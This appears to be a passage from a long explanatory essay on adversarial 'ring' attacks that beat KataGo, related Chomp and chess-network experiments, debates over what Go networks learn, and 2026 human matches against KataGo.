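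The poisoned square alone has g = 0. From two squares in a line, a player can only move to that single square, so the line has g = 1. From an L of three squares, a player can only move to a two-square line. The smallest number missing from the set {1} is 0, so the L has g = 0 and whoever must move from it loses. The first player therefore wins on a 2-by-2 board by taking the corner opposite the poison.

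The program played perfectly in the sample games that Kong and colleagues recorded on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards. It first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving a row and a column of equal length. Whenever the opponent then shortened one, the program shortened the other to match. This shortcut wins on any square board larger than 1 by 1, and a player can use it without knowing anything about Grundy numbers.

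A 9-by-10 board has no such symmetry, and there the same kind of program always went wrong on its first move. It made mistakes early on and played correctly only once few squares remained. In Connect Four, it usually left the best line within its first moves. The researchers then added a term to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{aux}}(s)=-\sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\log p(a\mid s),$$

where p is the network's policy and q puts nearly all its weight on the moves that the solver considers best. This rewards the network for matching those moves, but it doesn't provide the Grundy numbers themselves.

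| Game | Training | Perfect games out of 60 | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's moves | 34 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 0 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's moves | 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 | 85% | 77% |

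The last column comes from only 34 to 56 positions per game. In the 10-by-11 game, the program made no mistakes in 60 full games but missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions, so it had learned to handle the positions its own play leads to, not every legal one. Giving the network the last three positions instead of one didn't help in Chomp.

Each Chomp program trained on only about 7,000 games, compared with more than 100 million for KataGo, and longer training might have removed many of the errors. These experiments are better evidence of how a network can appear to have learned a general rule than of the limits of self-play.

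### How much rarity explains

Rarity explains the gift attack well. The network had the relevant rule as an input and the calculation takes only two or three moves, but the rule almost never changes the result. The added stones also fit this explanation, because strong players rarely make pointless moves in the middle of a fight.

Rarity explains only part of why ladders are difficult. The million human games that Ju and colleagues used contained more than 1.6 ladder positions per game on average, so networks encounter ladders constantly. Du points out that ladders of unusual length are rare, but ladders are also difficult because the answer depends on a long series of steps, and a mistake at any step can reverse it. Chomp shows this difficulty without any rarity, since the Grundy number determines who should win from the first move. The hand-made Go puzzle requires a similarly long run of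 correct replies.

A ring combines both difficulties, because few training games are decided by one and judging it requires the network to combine information from a large part of the board. As one would expect from this, further training affected the two attacks on KataGo very differently. After KataGo's developers added positions from the gift adversary's games to the training data, that adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, but a new ring adversary still beat the same network. The comparison is incomplete, because nobody appears to have trained a new adversary to look for other versions of the gift.

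## From the failures to a claim about what the networks learned

Many people have concluded from KataGo's lost rings that its network lacks a concept that human beginners have. The losses alone don't establish that. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The network misjudges positions that a beginner can be taught to judge.
2. Its errors follow the ring, not the general difficulty of the position.
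3. A system with the general concept would not make these errors.
4. The procedure that fails on rings is the one behind the network's normal success.

If all four premises are true, the network's skill at judging which groups will survive is heuristic. Some people go much further and describe the whole network as a collection of heuristics that never works out future moves internally. The premises don't support that claim, which needs its own evidence.

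The argument depends on the misjudged positions being simple. Nobody has a practical method for always determining who is winning on a full-size board, so every player relies on heuristics, and an error in a difficult fight is weak evidence about what a network learned. Counting the liberties of a chain is different, because a beginner can learn an exact method in a few minutes.

### Premise 1: a beginner can be taught to judge these positions

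Novices have beaten the original adversary in complete games. Tseng and colleagues describe the attack as consistent enough that people can understand it, copy it and teach novices how to stop it. Nobody appears to have taught a group of beginners and then tested them on the rings that beat KataGo, so the premise rests on individual games and expert judgement. This evidence is probably enough for the easiest positions, where the defender only has to capture a group that is short of liberties.

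A more serious objection is that the contest was unfair. The adversary played about a million games against an opponent that could not learn from them, and it could query that opponent's network at will. In the thread where Wu proposed the counting hypothesis, one participant compared this to having a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Someone could query the simulator millions of times, train a program to exploit it and then use the result against Carlsen. The participant thought it was borderline whether that person would really be the one beating Carlsen.

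The comparison was about who deserves the credit, but it also casts doubt on the premise. Every imperfect player loses to some opponent, so a long enough search against a Carlsen who could not adapt would presumably find a weakness too. Finding one in KataGo would then show only that KataGo is imperfect.

The kind of weakness the search finds matters more than the number of queries it takes. Against Carlsen, we would expect a search to find a long opening line that he misplays at move 25, which is useless if he varies at move 10. We would be astonished if it found that he leaves his queen undefended whenever the pawns form a certain shape, and that a club player could exploit this in game after game. We would then conclude that he misunderstood something about the shape, even if the search had taken a huge number of queries. KataGo's weakness is closer to this second kind, since Pelrine could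 carry out the plan from memory against several programs.

Wu had found the misjudgement before the adversary existed by setting up positions by hand, so exposing it did not require millions of queries. The adversary's training was necessary to discover how to lead KataGo into such positions from an empty board.

Another reply is that a human victim would learn between games. A person who lost three large rings in a row would be suspicious of the fourth. In the same discussion, someone expected Carlsen to have an answer ready for any refutation of an opening he kept playing. KataGo's 97% loss rate therefore exaggerates the contrast with people, because the experiment prevented KataGo from learning between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that would make the contest more equal by updating the victim while attackers are still searching for a way to beat it.

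KataGo's developers let it learn from rings over months of training, but not between games. They started 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions, or about 800 in every million. The networks learned to handle those rings, but new adversaries beat them with other rings. A person who needed 800 games to learn about one kind of ring and then lost to the next kind would seem to be missing the idea. Freezing the victim between games therefore explains part of the win rate, but not the slow and patchy learning.

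Human experts also see few of these positions. Wu says a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play and is usually news among Go commentators. Professionals need little practice with endangered rings, though, because they can apply what they know about other groups.

People have blind spots that someone with unlimited access might exploit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that image changes designed to mislead networks also bias people's choices slightly. That bias is much less serious than confidently losing a won game. But nobody can reset a top player's memory and play a million games against him, so it is unknown whether human Go players have a flaw as simple and damaging as KataGo's.

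Beginners also hear the rule of capture in words, and someone can warn them about rings in a sentence, whereas KataGo's network gets only positions, results and some precomputed facts. This may be why the beginner learns faster. But the premise is only that beginners can be taught to judge the positions, so this difference doesn't undermine it.

### Premise 2: the errors follow the ring

The edited positions are the main evidence. Breaking a ring removed the network's error even when the edit left the liberties, the fate of each group and the best moves unchanged. If the difficulty of the fight had caused the error, an equally hard fight around an open chain should have caused errors too.

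The same result answers the objection that the network has learned to count liberties but runs out of computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it gets a fixed amount of computation for each position. It might miscount for the same reason that a person with two seconds to count 20 liberties might, despite knowing exactly what a liberty is. But then it should do just as badly on an open chain of the same length, where information has even farther to travel from one end to the other.

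The evidence is good but comes from few documented positions and covers only the main attack. The ring is the clearest trigger for the error but may not be the only one, because KataGo also misjudges some large groups that don't form rings.

### Premise 3: a system with the general concept would not make these errors

People often fail to apply a concept they have. A professional who overlooks that a group is one move from capture still knows what capture is. The network doesn't get tired or distracted, so its errors need a different explanation. But it too could contain the right information without using it.

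In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, for example, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the moves that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, would choose at successive layers of its policy network. In some puzzles, an early layer favoured the correct move but later layers discarded it. Someone who saw only the final move would conclude that the network had never found the solution.

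KataGo's network could be similar. One group of channels might count a ring's liberties correctly while the value output relies on something else. The premise should therefore say that a system that had the general concept and relied on it to evaluate groups would not make these errors. This version is hard to deny, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The lost rings show that KataGo's evaluation doesn't rely on a correct count, or on any other sound test of whether the ring will survive, but a correct count could still exist somewhere in the network.

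Tseng and colleagues state the stronger conclusion that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs easily learn. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because the 2022 network's evaluation and several of its channels change sharply when a ring opens. Something in the network therefore distinguishes closed rings from open ones, but the network incorrectly evaluates how a closed ring affects the group's safety. The researchers' evidence supports this narrower claim well, especially since the problem persisted after training on many examples in which rings decided the game.

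Their paper also rules out the excuse that the programs had to be exploitable to be strong. In some image-recognition tasks, a program has to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to resist altered ones. Go has no such conflict in principle, because the correct evaluation of a ring is also the best one for ordinary play, and a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

Wu's explanation is that a real network has limited capacity and training rewards it for average results. Suppose endangered rings occur in 0.1% of games, and that in each of those games the network gives the eventual winner a 1% chance in a fifth of the positions. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, each such forecast has a penalty of about 4.6, so the misjudgement raises the average penalty over all positions by

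$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times 4.6 \approx 0.0009.$$

A tiny improvement in forecasting ordinary games would be worth as much in training as a correct method for rings. If the correct method took capacity away from ordinary games, training could easily favour the faulty one.

Wu adds that the correct method is hard for a convolutional network to learn. A person following a chain of stones repeats one step, moving to the next stone and looking for new liberties. The network can't reuse a step like that, because each layer has its own parameters and must learn separately to pass the information along. The network would also have to learn many times over how to keep track of the liberties it has already counted.

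Tseng and colleagues describe what the network fails to do, and Wu explains why training left it that way, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. Their implications for future programs differ. If rarity and difficulty are the whole explanation, enough varied examples should eventually produce a correct method. Tseng and colleagues also consider that possible, but think robust Go programs will probably require significant design changes.

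### A near miss, or a failure to converge?

Participants in the thread also argued about whether KataGo's error counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, is that the world favours certain high-level concepts and that very different learners will arrive at them. Liberties seem an ideal test because Go has simple rules and the concept has an exact definition.

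One participant called KataGo "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis, which they took to mean that natural concepts act as attractors. On this reading, a learner that comes close to the concept of a tree should end up with that concept, not one that matches it in all but a few odd cases. But KataGo seemed to have learned such a near match for the concept of liberties. The participant also rejected the defence that natural concepts are real but hard to find, arguing that if a corrupted version is as easy to learn as the original, it makes little sense to call the original natural.

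Wu answered that both ways of counting are simple. Ordinary games contain almost no data that would distinguish them, so a small difference in how easily a network learns each one can determine which it learns. On this account, the network learned a simple concept that differs from ours.

Someone else accepted that the case weakened the hypothesis but thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept. They expected that making a network more robust would also bring its concepts closer to the natural ones, though they later became less sure. Adversarial training the following year partly tested this prediction. Training on some rings helped the network with others, as it should have if the network was approaching the general concept, but it still lost to further rings.

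A third participant saw the attack as an example of natural abstraction. KataGo's mistakes are a much smaller subject than Go, and an adversary trained to exploit them has to find what they have in common. Pelrine's success fits this well, since a person could extract a short, usable idea from the adversary's games. But it shows only that the mistakes form a natural category, which doesn't help explain why KataGo failed to learn the concept of liberties.

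Several independently built programs all misjudged rings, as did a transformer and a network trained on human games. Their remarkable convergence supports the hypothesis, but they converged on a mistake, which counts against it. A defender can say that a concept is natural relative to a body of experience, and that in ordinary games the two ways of counting contain nearly the same information. This defense greatly weakens the hypothesis, because it would no longer imply that a learner's concepts will match ours in unfamiliar situations, which is one reason for wanting it to be true.

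The debate also rested on the assumption that KataGo miscounts liberties, but one person in the thread thought it had instead learned a flawed version of the rule that a group with two eyes is alive. If so, KataGo nearly learned the concept of life, not the concept of a liberty. Life is harder to define, so the case against convergence would be weaker.

### Premise 4: the same procedure is behind the normal success

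This premise is the weakest of the four because nobody has traced how a Go network evaluates a ring. If Wu's hypothesis is correct, the premise is true, because the same running total would produce both KataGo's success on ordinary groups and its failure on rings.

But the network might count liberties correctly on every group and let a shortcut that rates closed loops as safe override the count. In that case, its mistakes would not be evidence that it counts badly, just as an accountant who approves a trusted supplier's invoices without checking them may still add them up correctly.

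If the running total is faulty, KataGo never learned to count liberties in general, even though its counts are usually right. If a shortcut overrides a good count, then it did learn to count. Either way, its judgement of safety would be heuristic, because the whole procedure, including any shortcut, gives wrong answers on a recognisable class of legal positions.

The Leela Zero network has separate mechanisms for ladders running in different directions, although a person would regard these as one idea. KataGo may also judge groups by several partial methods that usually agree, rather than by a single procedure. "The procedure behind its normal success" would then be a loose name for all of these methods, and a failure on rings might involve only a few.

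So the argument supports its conclusion about how KataGo judges whether groups are safe better than it supports any claim about counting liberties. The first follows from the pattern of errors, but the second requires looking inside the network to identify the calculation. The conclusion covers only part of KataGo's skill. Nearly every evaluation in Go depends partly on whether groups will live, so a heuristic for judging this affects the whole game. But KataGo also has to choose openings, compare the sizes of moves and play the endgame, and the ring attack provides no evidence about how it does these things.

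### Whether networks look ahead internally

The ring attack can't establish that only the program's search looks ahead and that the network recognises good moves without working out what will happen next. Calling a network a collection of heuristics often implies this, but a network might follow short sequences internally and still misjudge a capture that takes many moves.

The best-known evidence of internal lookahead comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, so the researchers could look for information about a future move at the square where the piece would land.

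They used puzzles with a clear best line: a move by the player, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. They replaced the network's activations at particular squares with activations from an altered position. Replacing them at the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads, the parts that carry information between squares, passed information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A small added network could also identify the player's second move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy in positions where the main network found a single best line.

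The interventions are the most important part of this evidence, because they show that the network uses information about later moves and doesn't merely contain it. So at least one chess network does look ahead, contrary to the claim that such networks never do.

The evidence of lookahead in the chess network doesn't show that the network carries out a general search. The researchers chose tactical puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, and they mainly followed one line over three moves, so lookahead might work only in familiar kinds of tactics. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz extended the work and found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varied greatly from position to position.

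That variation suggests that a network can both look ahead and rely on heuristics. It can work out several future moves using a method that is reliable only in common positions. Such a method would be a heuristic in the sense used here, though a sophisticated one.

How much of this applies to Go is uncertain. Leela Chess Zero's transformer can pass information directly between distant squares, while KataGo's 2022 network mostly passed it from neighbour to neighbour. Leela Zero's network can detect, without search, a stone that would break a distant ladder, so a convolutional Go network can at least learn a shortcut for the outcome of a long sequence. Any internal lookahead KataGo has falls well short on rings, since its win forecasts often stay above 99% until just before the capture.

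The claim that the whole network lacks lookahead therefore has little support. Nobody has found evidence of lookahead in KataGo like the evidence Jenner and colleagues found in the chess network, but there appears to be no comparable published search.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

The forum post about Pelrine's games originally said that Go had been "un-solved". Several readers objected, because a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, and nobody knows that for full-size Go. The author then changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, which led to a different disagreement.

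The new title has some support, since a program hardly seems superhuman if a person can beat it 14 times out of 15. One reader objected that a computer had found Pelrine's strategy. Another asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened version, since KataGo used 100,000 visits per move against him and ten million in some of its games against the adversary. The reply was that Wang and colleagues considered KataGo strongly superhuman, meaning more than 500 rating points above the best human, at just 512 visits.

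The two sides largely agree on the facts but mean different things by "superhuman." In one sense, a program is superhuman if it gets better results than any person against the usual range of opponents. KataGo easily meets this standard, and both teams use the word this way in their visit thresholds. In the other sense, a program is superhuman only if no person can reliably beat it by any method, a standard the 2022 network doesn't meet.

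The ambiguity causes errors when someone argues from one sense to the other. A program can get better results than any human without understanding everything humans understand about the game. A human win also doesn't show that the program is weak in general or has a conceptual flaw. Two reports from the summer of 2026 make it easy to confuse these things.

### Shin Jinseo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention this handicap. The article also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so in 2023 without a head start. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, mentions the handicap and claims only that Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official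 game.

Two stones are a large advantage at this level. Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). That estimate assumes much stronger play than a human can sustain. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that before the match, Shin had never beaten KataGo in practice with two stones, only with three.

KataGo won the first game after an unexpected third move upset Shin's preparation and a slight mistake at move 90 let it take control. In the second, Shin chose the Flying Dagger corner opening. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that this settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game, Shin again avoided complicated fighting, built a strong position from the top to the centre, and won by 11.5 points.

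None of these accounts describes a large ring or any other known trick. Shin kept an early lead by playing solid Go, so the match is evidence about KataGo's strength, not about the flaw the adversaries exploit. Even that evidence is limited, because with two wins in three games, Shin's true chance of winning such a game could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

Critics also complained that KataGo was not running at its best settings, according to 网易's *申真谞赢了AI，但这场“人机大战”的争议比胜负更精彩* (2026). KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, with 20 seconds per move and no computing while Shin was thinking, whereas Shin had five hours. Wang and colleagues give a figure of more than an hour for ten million visits, a speed that would allow up to about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds. The 2026 network and hardware were different, so this is only a rough guide, but even a tenth as many visits would be far above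 either threshold for superhuman play. The time limit may have weakened KataGo somewhat without bringing it down to human level.

The best player in the world took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won narrowly over three games, whereas Pelrine, a strong amateur, once gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won by capturing a ring. They faced different versions of KataGo three years apart, and the newer one had trained on rings. Even so, no measure of general skill would put the amateur so far ahead of the professional, so the ring games need an explanation specific to rings.

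### Ke Jie's remarks

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people had found a way to beat the strongest programs. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the method is to pretend to be hopeless at Go. The player makes messy moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses. Ke said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, that people then learned to do the same, and that it could work even when the program started with nine extra stones. He described this as exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength.

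The report doesn't mention rings, but the other details match the ring attack. The weak program sounds like Wang and colleagues' adversary, and Pelrine had won with the same nine-stone handicap. In the thread with Wu's comments, a member of the research team wrote that a Bilibili user appeared to have repeated the manual attack against several versions of KataGo at nine stones. So Ke was probably describing the known attack. Without a game record, nobody can tell whether he had tried it himself or whether it works against the newest networks.

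Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about the bug. AlphaGo plausibly had the flaw, because similar programs misjudge rings. But "certainly" is too strong, since no published test shows how that version of AlphaGo handled rings, and even Pelrine needed repeated attempts against networks that had trained on them.

The adversary's bad moves work only because some of them prepare the capture of a group that KataGo evaluates as safe. Strange or bad moves are not enough on their own, since scripts that played at random almost never beat the patched 2022 network. "Pretending to be hopeless" therefore describes how the attack looks but is a poor explanation of why it works.
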